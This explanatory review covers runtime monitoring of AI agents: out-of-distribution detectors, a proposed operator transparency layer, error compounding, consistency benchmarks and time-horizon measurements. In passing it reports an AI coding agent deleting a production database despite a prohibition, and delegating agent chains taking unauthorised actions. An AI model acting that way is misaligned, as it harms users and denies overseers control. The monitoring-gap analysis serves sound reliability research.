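# Reliability of AI agents in operation: runtime monitoring with out-of-distribution detection

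## What agents, reliability and runtime monitoring are

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little step-by-step human direction. For example, if a user asks for help baking a cake tonight, the agent works out the ingredients, finds vendors and orders a delivery. A conventional model only maps one input to one output, as when an image classifier labels a photograph.

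A runtime monitor watches a deployed system while it works and flags inputs, steps or outputs that may be unsafe to rely on. A common approach for conventional models is to check for out-of-distribution (OOD) data, meaning incoming data that no longer resemble the training data. In *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025) proposed applying this approach to agents and adding a second tool that shows a human operator how the agent is responding to the unfamiliar input. How well that could work depends on what counts as an agent, a failure and an alert.

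### Four characteristics of an agent

In the 2023 OpenAI white paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues argued that no clear line separates agents from other AI systems. They described being an agent as a matter of degree, along four dimensions. The examples below are theirs.

| Characteristic | What it measures | Lower | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal complexity | How hard the goal would be for a human, and how wide a range of goals the system can achieve | A classifier that sorts texts into law or programming | A system that correctly answers analytical questions in both fields |
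| Environmental complexity | How varied the settings are: domains, parties involved, time spans, outside tools | A program that plays only chess | A program that plays any board game expertly |
| Adaptability | How well the system reacts to novel or unexpected circumstances | Rule-based automated customer service | A human representative |
| Autonomy | How far the system achieves its goals without human intervention or supervision | A car that needs a driver throughout | A car that drives itself under certain circumstances |

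Shavit and colleagues call the last attribute "independent execution", but "autonomy" is the more common word. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) tabulates literature in which much the same attributes recur.

The dimensions are easier to describe than to measure. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) suggests plan length, the number of steps a goal requires, as a rough proxy for goal complexity, and notes that competing objectives and constraints also add complexity. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) catalogued 30 deployed agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. For inclusion, they required, among other things, write access to a computer and at least three autonomous tool calls (requests that the model sends to outside software). They also replaced Shavit and colleagues' adaptability with generality, the ability to handle vague instructions and new tasks. Some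 chat products now meet these criteria. Flehmig and colleagues gave ChatGPT on its own as an example of a system that is not an agent, but the index includes ChatGPT Agent.

Flehmig and colleagues attribute unreliability in operation to two of the four characteristics. The environment changes in ways that nobody could test for in advance, and the agent cannot yet adapt well enough to keep up. They exclude autonomy because it raises the question of whether the agent's methods fit human values, which is separate from whether it completes the task. They exclude goal complexity because developers establish before release that the system can handle the variety of tasks. The second exclusion is weaker, because testing will rarely have shown this for an agent with a long and open-ended list of tasks.

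### What a claim of reliability has to contain

Operational reliability is how dependably a deployed system does its intended task over a stated period and under stated conditions. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) write in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a reliability claim is meaningful only with a definition of failure, an operational envelope (the users, inputs, tools and conditions that the claim covers) and documented evidence from testing and use.

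Pan and colleagues work through a case with self-driving cars. The envelope is public roads in California from December 2017 to November 2019. A failure is a disengagement, meaning an exit from autonomous mode, not a crash. The evidence is the event and mileage records that testers had to file. Zoox's cars disengaged about seven times as often per mile as Waymo's (0.593 against 0.083 disengagements per thousand miles), although Waymo's had more disengagements in total (224 against 58). They also point out that this definition of failure misses cases where a car behaves dangerously but nobody takes over.

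For agents, hours of work or number of tool calls would replace distance driven, and the definition of failure has to cover more than the final answer. Pan and colleagues count it as a failure when an agent reaches a correct result through an unsafe or unauthorised action. They consider an agent to have behaved reliably when it recognises that its reasoning is incomplete and hands the case to a person. Average accuracy on a benchmark does not measure either behaviour.

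### Why testing before release does not settle the matter

Developers test a model by comparing its outputs with known correct answers. Those answers are not available at runtime, and there would be little reason to run the agent if they were. A monitor therefore usually cannot check for errors directly and has to rely on signs of them.

The other difficulty is coverage. Testers commonly assume that the data a system meets in use come from the same distribution as the training and test data, which engineers call the closed-world assumption. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes how this assumption fails. Developers define an operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions under which the system is meant to work, and the model then learns an approximation of that domain, with gaps.

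Their example is a traffic-sign detector built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD. A rare European sign is inside it, but the model may never have learned the sign because only a few training images showed it. The model can also fail to learn a sign because the developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score. Comparing each sign with the written ODD would catch only the Chinese one.

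Test results may also no longer hold after a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow changes, so Pan and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts after each such change. Field monitoring covers the time between rounds of testing, and the EU's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems.

### Two kinds of shift

Write $X$ for the inputs and $Y$ for the correct answers. Under covariate shift the inputs look different but the correct answers follow the same rule. In the notation of *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025),

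$$P^{tr}(X) \neq P^{te}(X), \qquad P^{tr}(Y|X) = P^{te}(Y|X),$$

where *tr* marks the training data and *te* the data met later. Under semantic shift the rule itself no longer fits, because inputs carry new meanings or belong to new classes. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) has a driving example of each. Night-time is a covariate shift: the categories are familiar, though performance may drop. A first encounter with a bicycle, for a system that has no such category, is a semantic shift.

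Covariate shift and semantic shift need different responses. A well-trained model should often cope with covariate shift, so an alert each time the light changes would be a nuisance. Under semantic shift, a conventional model has no correct answer available, though an agent might in principle adapt.

Real cases do not always fit into just one kind of shift. Hodge and colleagues list among the causes of covariate shift a software module that assumes Celsius where the rest of the system assumes Fahrenheit. But a reading of 30 is a warm day in Celsius and below freezing in Fahrenheit, so the rule that links the number to its meaning has changed as well. Detectors can also confuse the two kinds. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that leading methods designed to catch semantic shift relied heavily on covariate shift, so they could easily reject familiar classes that merely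 looked different.

Either kind of shift can appear as a single unusual input (an outlier) or as a lasting change in the input stream (data drift). Flehmig and colleagues treat drift as a series of consecutive OOD inputs, but they concede that this may miss aspects of change over time.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most monitors give each case a score, with a higher score meaning the case is more suspicious. Someone picks a threshold, and the monitor flags every case that scores above it. A false alarm is a flag on a sound case, and a missed failure is a failing case that the monitor doesn't flag.

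In a made-up example, a monitor scored ten outputs. The three wrong outputs scored 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the seven correct ones scored 0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1.

| Threshold | Flags | Failures caught | False alarms | Missed failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.35 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Lowering the threshold catches the last failure but causes one more false alarm. No threshold classifies every output correctly, because one sound output scored higher than two of the wrong ones.

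AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures the monitor's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that the monitor ranks a random failing case above a random sound one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In this example, the three failing and seven sound cases form 21 pairs. The failing case scored 0.9 ranks above all seven sound cases, the one scored 0.7 above six and the one scored 0.4 above five. The monitor therefore ranks 18 of the 21 pairs correctly, an AUROC of about 0.86.

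A monitor with a respectable AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose the threshold stays at 0.6 and the error rates stay the same, but only 30 of 7,030 outputs are failures. The monitor then catches 20 of the failures and raises 1,000 false alarms, so about one alert in fifty is genuine.

Researchers often compute AUROC to measure how well a detector ranks OOD inputs above familiar ones, and the result may not carry over to detecting failures. AUROC also measures only ranking, not calibration. In a well-calibrated system, about 80% of the outputs given 80% confidence are correct. Good ranking doesn't guarantee good calibration, or vice versa, and Pan and colleagues want both measured wherever a confidence threshold determines whether the system acts, abstains or calls a person.

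### The two-layer proposal

Flehmig and colleagues start from the weakness of the novelty alert. An agent is supposed to cope with new circumstances, so the news that an input is new does not tell the operator whether anything has gone wrong. Their framework runs in this order:

1. A separate OOD detector watches each data stream that enters the agent, for instance one for images, one for audio and one for text.
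2. When any detector finds an unfamiliar input, it raises an alert, and the alert activates the transparency layer, the tools that show an operator how the system arrived at its output.
3. The transparency layer, usually a single monitor for the whole agent, produces a report on how the agent is handling that input. The report might contain the agent's reasoning trace.
4. A human operator reads the alert and the report together and lets the agent proceed, interrupts it or starts a fallback, a simpler and more conservative action.

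Because the report appears only after a novelty alert, the operator receives neither if the agent makes a mistake on an input that every detector classifies as familiar. The proposal does not discuss this consequence at length.

The example is hydrogen bunkering, the transfer of hydrogen fuel into a ship's tank. Hydrogen is colourless and odourless, burns at concentrations from 4 to 75% in air and takes very little energy to ignite. An agent reads the sensors to prevent leaks of liquid hydrogen, and can start control actions itself. The detector on the pressure-sensor stream flags a reading unlike anything in the training data. The transparency layer captures the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer or action. The operator sees that the agent has recognised a possible sign of a coming leak and has already begun a conservative control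 action. The operator acknowledges the alert and lets the agent continue.

This is the favorable case. Flehmig and colleagues do not work through the harder one, in which the agent writes an equally fluent account of a wrong diagnosis, although they warn that a chain of thought may not reflect what actually produced the answer. They also limit the framework to settings that do not require real-time decisions. Yet a later paper on compressed hydrogen, *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026), describes leaks that evolve over seconds and operators who must decide within minutes. The case study in *The Missing Variable* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) uses a warning model that looks 200 seconds ahead, and reading a reasoning trace would use up part of that time.

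The proposal is conceptual, and nobody has yet shown that it works. The chapter proposing it reports no experiment and calls it a blueprint that lacks extensive empirical validation. The 2026 paper includes such a monitoring component in a system design, but its results cover only the two prediction models, which estimate the leak rate and forecast how the gas will spread. It reports no alert rate, count of missed failures or trial with operators. The AI in that design is also not an agent in the sense used above, because it only advises. An independent emergency shutdown system that uses no AI closes the valves once the gas reaches a flammable concentration.

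### What the proposal assumes

The argument for the framework rests on stated assumptions, each of which excludes a class of failure. The largest is that development and testing went perfectly, so that the agent scored full marks on balanced, unbiased data before release. Flehmig and colleagues say this is impossible in practice for complex agents, but they assume it to isolate what goes wrong later. The argument also depends heavily on this assumption. Real agents make mistakes on familiar inputs too, but if an agent never did, every failure would have to come from an unfamiliar input, and a novelty detector would plainly be the right first layer.

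They also assume that the hardware, software dependencies and connections to outside services all work. In the hydrogen example, this rules out a broken sensor, the most ordinary explanation for a strange pressure reading. Hodge and colleagues put system faults, including degraded sensors, first in their list of causes of covariate shift.

A third assumption is that ordinary cybersecurity handles attackers, so unfamiliar inputs arise by accident and are not designed to evade the detector.

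Flehmig and colleagues measure performance only by task success, the proportion of the tasks required to reach the goal that the agent executes correctly. They chose this measure because it is clear and because no standard measure for agents exists. It doesn't account for whether an action was authorized, so an agent that stops the leak by doing something it had no authority to do would still get a perfect score.

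## How agents become unreliable in operation

Flehmig and colleagues blame agents' unreliability in operation on unpredictable environments and weak adaptation, and they argue that conventional models share this problem. The severity may differ, since a conventional model usually needs retraining when its environment changes, whereas an agent might adapt while it works. Because the cause is the same, they expect novelty detectors built for conventional models to remain useful for agents.

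Part of this account is surely right, but it assumes that the agent was flawless before release and so has no errors to accumulate. If an agent does make errors, goal complexity and autonomy both matter. A complex goal takes more steps, and the agent can make a mistake at each one. An autonomous agent takes those steps without anyone correcting its mistakes along the way.

Developers currently do very little testing of the least predictable part of an agent. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents that carry out long tasks, cites a study of 39 open-source agent frameworks and 439 applications, which found that developers put over 70% of their testing effort into tools and workflows, under 5% into the model's planning and under 1% into prompts.

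### How small errors add up

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, errors at different steps are independent, and a single error makes the task fail. The agent then completes a $t$-step task with probability $p^t$. At 99% per step, it completes a 50-step task about 60% of the time.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the formula round to find how long a task an agent can complete at a chosen success rate $s$:

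$$H_s(p) \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Success per step | Success over 50 steps | Longest task at 50% success | Longest task at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8% | 13 steps | 4 steps |
| 99% | 60% | 68 steps | 22 steps |
| 99.8% | 90% | 346 steps | 111 steps |
| 99.9% | 95% | 692 steps | 223 steps |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% makes the longest feasible task about ten times longer, but it looks like a small gain on a short test. Sinha and colleagues conclude that short benchmarks can make progress look slower than it is.

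If an agent errs on 1% of steps and a check catches and repairs 80% of those errors, only 0.2% of steps stay wrong, as in the 99.8% row. The check raises success over 50 steps from about 60% to about 90%.

Agents on their own may repair far fewer of their errors. *ReflectPO* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on two benchmarks of multi-turn tool use. A stronger model marked each error and judged whether the agent later recovered from it. The agent made at least one error in 79% of runs on one benchmark and 96% on the other, and it recovered from only about 19% of its wrong steps. In the example above, a 19% repair rate would raise success from 60% to about 66%. A larger model might well do better, and the figures depend on the judge's accuracy.

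Greater capability may not solve this problem. *The Horizon Gap* cites a comparison of three models in which the weakest, GPT-3.5, corrected 26.8% of its own errors and the strongest only 16.7%. A proposed explanation is that stronger models make fewer errors, but the remaining ones are deeper and harder for them to find. The models compared are old, so the numbers may not hold today. The survey finds that correction works better when it has some external grounding. An 80% repair rate is therefore more plausible for a check with its own source of evidence, such as a software test, than for a model rereading its work.

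### When errors share a cause

The multiplication above assumes that errors at different steps are independent, but they often occur together. A hypothetical agent makes no mistakes in 90% of its runs. In the other 10%, it misreads a date format at the start and then gets 10% of its steps wrong. Its average error rate is still 1% per step, yet it completes about 90% of 50-step tasks, instead of the 60% expected if errors were independent, because the errors are concentrated in fewer runs, which tend to contain several each.

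Checks also help less when their failures share a cause. Two independent checks that each catch 80% of errors would together miss 4%, and success over 50 steps would reach 98%. If both miss the same errors, the second adds nothing and success stays at 90%. This is a risk when the same model does the work and reviews it. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying their separate reliabilities gave misleading results.

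Long runs show this kind of clustering. *The Horizon Gap* describes Vending-Bench, a test in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business. Some runs exceed 20 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a "meltdown" loop and rarely recovered. These breakdowns had no clear link to the filling of the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). The survey treats the assumption that errors are independent as a useful null model (a baseline to compare results with), not as an established law.

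### How an agent's own errors change its later inputs

An agent's output becomes part of what it reads next, so a mistake can affect later steps, whereas an image classifier that mislabels one photograph can still label the next correctly. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how mistakes persist in intermediate tables, partial code edits and stored hypotheses, which later steps reuse as if they were correct. For example, if an agent omits a filter from an early database query, it may over-count in every later calculation and produce a final report that is internally consistent but wrong.

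An early mistake can also take the agent into situations its training did not prepare it for. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes the result as a shifted distribution of states, meaning that the agent makes its later decisions in circumstances it would not have met without the first error. Because the agent itself causes this shift, it can happen even when the environment has not changed.

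Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out in 2010 how bad this can get in imitation learning, where a system learns by copying an expert. A system that learns to drive from a careful driver sees few examples of a car halfway off the road, so it has little to copy if it drifts there.

Say the system errs with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step while it remains in situations that the expert would meet. In the worst case, its first error leaves it lost, and it gets every remaining step wrong. Over $T$ steps, the expected number of wrong steps is then at most

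$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T-t+1) = \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2} \le T^2\varepsilon .$$

The bound grows roughly with the square of the task's length. For $\varepsilon$ = 1% and 50 steps, the bound is 12.75 wrong steps, compared with 0.5 if each error stayed isolated.

If the system recovers from each mistake after at most five wrong steps, however, the expected total is at most 2.5 wrong steps, and it grows only in proportion to $T$. The bound is only suggestive for language models because many of them, after learning to imitate human text, undergo reinforcement learning (training by reward for success), which can give them practice in recovering from their own mistakes.

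Agents can also lose information, because many compress their history when it grows too long. *The Horizon Gap* cites work showing that this compression can silently delete safety constraints given at the start of a task, because a constraint may not come up until the agent breaks it.

### Whether past errors breed new ones

Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The models came from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families and answered without reasoning first. All but the smallest got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

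More runs would fail over time even at a constant error rate, but the accuracy of individual turns also fell. The growing length of the conversation or the model's own earlier mistakes could have caused this drop.

The researchers rewrote the conversation history to separate the effect of its length from the effect of earlier errors. When every earlier answer was correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as they put more wrong answers into the history, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters showed almost no length effect over 100 turns, but they still made more errors when the history was full of errors.

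Reasoning before answering removed the self-conditioning effect. With thinking enabled, Qwen3 models had stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may train a model to complete the task instead of continuing the pattern in its context. Another possible reason they give is that these models no longer see their reasoning from earlier turns, so they work out each turn afresh. Since many current agents reason before they act, self-conditioning may be a smaller problem for them than the main result suggests.

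Simpler remedies had mixed success. Asking a model to recheck its total at every turn used up the context window, and some models made arithmetic mistakes while rechecking. Showing the model only its most recent turns helped, but that works only when the task does not depend on older information.

Because the task is artificial, Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three more realistic benchmarks. They judged that roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) and 33% on WebShop (online shopping) resembled self-conditioning. These estimates are rough, and the researchers acknowledge that judging whether a step was correct is subjective on such tasks.

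An error can also do lasting damage without causing further errors. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process ledger records one at a time, with reasoning mode off. For each record, the model had to write a running count, do a small sum and say whether it had seen the record before. In 20 undisturbed runs of 400 steps, it never miscounted.

In a follow-up, at about step 100, Serval changed the count in one of the model's own answers to ten more than the true value. In all 20 runs, the model was still counting from the wrong number 16 to 20 steps later. When each later message began with a reminder of the true count, all 20 runs returned to the right count within two steps.

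After the change, the model added one correctly each time, so a monitor that checked each step separately would have found no errors. The reminder is less practical than it sounds, because the program that supplied it already had the right answer.

Serval found that harmless text could cause failures too. When a block of irrelevant prose and codes preceded each record, the model lost count in all 20 runs, while any effect on its sums was much smaller and indistinguishable from zero. In every run that repeated the task's rules before each record, the model made mistakes recognising duplicates within 25 steps. The added text did not change any correct answer, so it was at most a covariate shift, which a well-trained system should often withstand. These results come from one small model on one simple task, so they are weak evidence of how often larger agents lose count.

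### The same task, run five times

Agents can also be unreliable on tasks of ordinary length. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., ICML 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench (tau-bench). The 165 tasks they took from GAIA call for web browsing, file handling and reasoning over several steps. In τ-bench, the agent serves a simulated airline customer and changes bookings in a database. They used only the 26 verified airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

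For each model and benchmark, they did the following:

- They ran every task five times. Where a model allowed it, they set the temperature (the randomness in its choice of words) to zero.
- They had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each instruction, with the typos and abbreviations of real users.
- They injected faults such as timeouts and server errors into tool calls with a probability of 20%.
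- They changed the format of data and tools, for example by renaming fields or rewriting dates.
- They asked the agent after each task how confident it was, from 0 to 100.
- They had a language model check the record of each run for rule violations.

These runs yield twelve measures in four groups: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The central consistency measure scores each task as $(2q-1)^2$, where $q$ is the share of its runs that succeed, and averages over all tasks. A task that the agent always solves or always fails scores 1. Four successes in five score 0.36, and three in five score 0.04. This formula corrects a mistake in an early preprint. With only five runs per task, it makes the agent's score slightly too high. An agent that succeeded by coin flip would average 0.2 instead of 0.

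Two other measures show why this matters. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. For an agent that succeeds with probability $p$ on each attempt, they are $1-(1-p)^k$ and $p^k$. Compare two made-up agents with the same average accuracy:

| Measure | Always solves the same 80% of tasks | Solves every task 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
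| Average accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| pass@5 | 80% | 99.97% |
| pass^5 | 80% | 33% |
| Consistency over many runs | 1 | 0.36 |

The agent in the right-hand column almost always succeeds when a user can try five times and keep the best result, but it fails two times out of three when all five attempts must succeed. The agent in the left-hand column is easier to deploy because its owner can learn which tasks not to give it.

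**Consistency.** Outcome consistency was low for all the models. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run. They tended to choose the same types of action in each run but in a different order, and the amount of computation they used varied widely, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways and so vary more between runs.

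Most models were robust to injected faults and changed formats, keeping nearly all their accuracy. Paraphrasing had a larger effect. Several models lost a good deal of accuracy on GAIA, although most of the leading ones lost little on τ-bench. The result for faults may be too favourable, because in the published pseudocode the program that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with rising odds of success. With those odds, a fault reaches the agent in only about one call in fifty.

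**Predictability.** Calibration improved noticeably in recent models and was best in Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination, measured as the AUROC of the agent's stated confidence, improved on τ-bench but stagnated or worsened on GAIA. Even on τ-bench, accepting only answers with high stated confidence worked no better for most models than accepting answers at random. An operator could use such an agent's stated confidence to estimate roughly how often it succeeds, but not to predict which tasks it will fail.

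**Safety.** The newest models broke fewer rules, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund.

Accuracy rose steadily across the model generations, while the combined reliability score, which leaves safety out, rose only slightly. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and almost absent on GAIA. These results could be off in either direction because the study covers only two benchmarks, one with just 26 tasks, and connects the models to their tools with one piece of software per benchmark.

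The repeated runs are hard to explain by a single root cause in the environment. The task and instruction were the same each time, although some of the surroundings varied because GAIA agents browse the live web and a simulated customer may phrase things differently. A novelty detector that scored the instruction would give all five runs the same score, whether they failed or succeeded.

### Whether enough capability would make reliability redundant

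Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs separate study while agents remain imperfect. Two such agents with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways, as in the table above. The paper accepts that an agent capable enough to always succeed would be perfectly consistent, and perfectly calibrated if it always reported full confidence. But it gives this case little practical relevance, because current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve.

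The objection is stronger than this reply suggests, because the consistency formula guarantees a high score when accuracy is high. An agent with average accuracy $a$ must score at least $(2a-1)^2$, which is 0.36 at 80% accuracy and 0.81 at 95%, so capability gains alone would eventually raise the score. Even so, a 95% accurate agent whose failures are spread evenly across tasks would succeed on all five attempts at a task only 77% of the time. For work that must succeed every time, measuring consistency separately therefore stays useful well beyond the accuracy at which a benchmark starts to look solved.

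### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length is the time a skilled person would need. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is closer to what an operator would want.

In November 2025, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, a ratio of more than ten. If errors occurred at a constant rate, the ratio would be about three, by the formula given earlier. Factors besides task length evidently affect whether the model fails. It fails some short tasks and completes some long ones, so length alone is a poor guide to whether a particular run can be trusted.

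Horizons have since grown quickly. "Time Horizon 1.1" (METR, January 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes on a revised set of tasks and found that the 50% horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. The 80% horizon is growing too, with a doubling time of 4.2 months according to "How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?" (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026).

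In "Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models" (May 2026), METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Two months earlier, a correction in its "Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results" lowered recent models' values by up to 20%. According to *The Horizon Gap*, researchers still dispute whether human completion times on benchmark tasks carry over to messier work.

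A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person 16 hours, not to how long an agent can run unattended. Half the attempts fail at the 50% level, and even at the 80% level one in five fails.

### What autonomy adds

Autonomy would affect how much harm each error does even if it did not change how many errors an agent makes. Rabanser and colleagues compare a coding assistant, whose suggestions a person reviews, with an unattended system whose output takes effect immediately. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when unattended.

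Their example of a failure in use is an AI coding assistant from the software company Replit, which in 2025 deleted a production database (the live data of a working service) despite instructions forbidding it. They argue that two of their tests could have revealed the weakness beforehand. One measures how severe the agent's errors are, and the other checks whether it still obeys the prohibition when the instructions are rephrased. They did not test Replit's agent, so this is a judgement in hindsight.

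Pan and colleagues describe a broader class of failures in which each output looks plausible but the agent's working loop breaks down. The agent may pick the wrong tool, trust outdated memory, skip a check, retry without limit or ask for help too late. They also cite experiments on chains of agents that delegate work to one another. In some, longer chains completed more tasks but also took more unauthorised actions, so they would appear more reliable if measured by task success alone.

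## How out-of-distribution detectors score an input

In the two-layer proposal, the operator learns of a problem only if an OOD detector raises an alert. Most detectors score an input by the same procedure:

1. Choose a representation: the raw input, or numbers that a neural network computes from it.
2. Fit a description of familiar data in that representation, such as an average and a spread.
3. Compute a score for how badly a new input fits the description.
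4. Set a threshold using familiar data that played no part in the fitting.
5. Flag any input whose score exceeds the threshold.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) describes the fitted detector as a one-class classifier, which learns what familiar data look like without any examples of unfamiliar data. Some of the detectors below skip step 2 because they reuse a classifier already trained on the familiar data.

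Papers disagree on whether a high score means familiar or unfamiliar. As before, a higher score $S(x)$ means a more suspicious input $x$.

### Scores from a classifier's output

Most of this research concerns image classifiers. A neural network turns the image into a list of numbers called features, then turns the features into one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits $f_1, \dots, f_K$ into probabilities that add up to one:

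$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f_i(x)}}$$

**Maximum softmax probability.** In 2016, Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed using a classifier's largest softmax probability as a baseline detector. The score is $S(x) = 1 - \max_k p_k(x)$, where $p_k(x)$ is the probability the classifier assigns to class $k$. This assumes that a classifier spreads its probability more evenly across the classes when an image is unfamiliar. The score takes almost no extra computation, since the classifier already computes the probabilities.

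The weakness is that the probabilities must add up to one even if none of the classes fits. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that receives a picture of an airplane. If the airplane shares the features that separate cats from dogs, the classifier may label it with high confidence. A familiar image can also be wrongly flagged as out-of-distribution if it is ambiguous between two known classes and so gets a low top probability.

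**Energy score.** Softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, so it discards their overall level. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps it:

$$S(x) = E(x) = -\log \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f_i(x)}$$

The energy is close to the negative of the largest logit whenever one logit dominates. Take two inputs to a three-class classifier:

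| Logits | Largest softmax probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 2, 1) | 0.9995 | about −10 |
| (3, −5, −6) | 0.9995 | about −3 |

The second set of logits is the first with 7 subtracted from each. Softmax gives both sets the same probabilities, but an energy threshold of −5 would accept the first input and flag the second. Liu and colleagues found a similar pair of real images, where a classifier of animals and vehicles gave an in-distribution image a top probability of 1.0 and a photograph of a house number 0.99, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

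In tests on six sets of unfamiliar images, with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar ones, the energy score accepted 33% of the unfamiliar images, compared with 51% for the softmax score. Ranking, measured by AUROC, improved much less. The average rose from 0.909 to 0.919, and AUROC fell on two of the six sets.

Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of familiar inputs. Training does tend to do this, but as a by-product, because the usual loss depends only on the softmax probabilities. That loss would be identical for the two inputs in the table, and nothing guarantees that an unfamiliar input will get small logits.

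They therefore also retrained the classifier to widen the gap, using a large collection of web images as examples of unfamiliar data. The share getting through dropped to about 3%. However, *OpenOOD v1.5*, a comparison of about 40 methods by Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), found that training with unfamiliar examples helped mainly when the test images resembled those examples.

### Scores from distance

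The next two methods use the features that the network computes just before its logits. They assume that unfamiliar inputs have features far from those of the training data.

**Mahalanobis distance.** The designer computes the average feature vector $\mu_c$ for each class and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. With $z$ for the new input's features, the score is the squared distance to the nearest class average:

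$$S(x) = \min_c \,(z - \mu_c)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (z - \mu_c)$$

The covariance matrix makes the score sensitive to unusual combinations of values, even when each value is normal on its own. Suppose a tank's pressure and temperature usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. If both are 1.5 standard deviations above average, the score is about 2.4. If pressure is 1.5 standard deviations above average and temperature is 1.5 below, the score is 45. Checking each sensor against its own limit would not distinguish the two cases.

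**Nearest-neighbour distance.** This method stores the features of the training examples and measures how far the new input is from the $k$-th closest:

$$S(x) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

Designers usually scale every feature vector to length one before computing nearest-neighbour distances. The method needs no class labels and makes no assumption about the shape of the data. If a class forms two separate clusters, its average lies in the empty space between them. An input near that average gets a low Mahalanobis score but a high nearest-neighbour score.

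The drawback of nearest-neighbour search is that it requires storing and searching the training features. Zhang and colleagues list it among the methods that can be orders of magnitude slower than a plain classifier, and they warn that the stored features could expose private training data.

Both distances fail if the network never learned the features that distinguish out-of-distribution inputs from its training data. Li and colleagues trained a small network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then used it to detect dogs as out-of-distribution. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, so the features of the two overlapped heavily, and Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of only 0.537.

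To estimate how much of the problem lies in the features themselves, researchers trained a linear classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar features from four ImageNet models. (ImageNet is a standard collection of photographs, and the common version has 1,000 classes.) No real detector sees the unfamiliar data beforehand, but even with that advantage, the classifier couldn't cleanly separate the harder sets. A more flexible classifier might do somewhat better.

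Irrelevant features cause further errors. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions in feature space that best separated a given unfamiliar set from familiar data, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one set made detection worse on others, so a designer can't choose them without knowing which unfamiliar inputs the agent will encounter.

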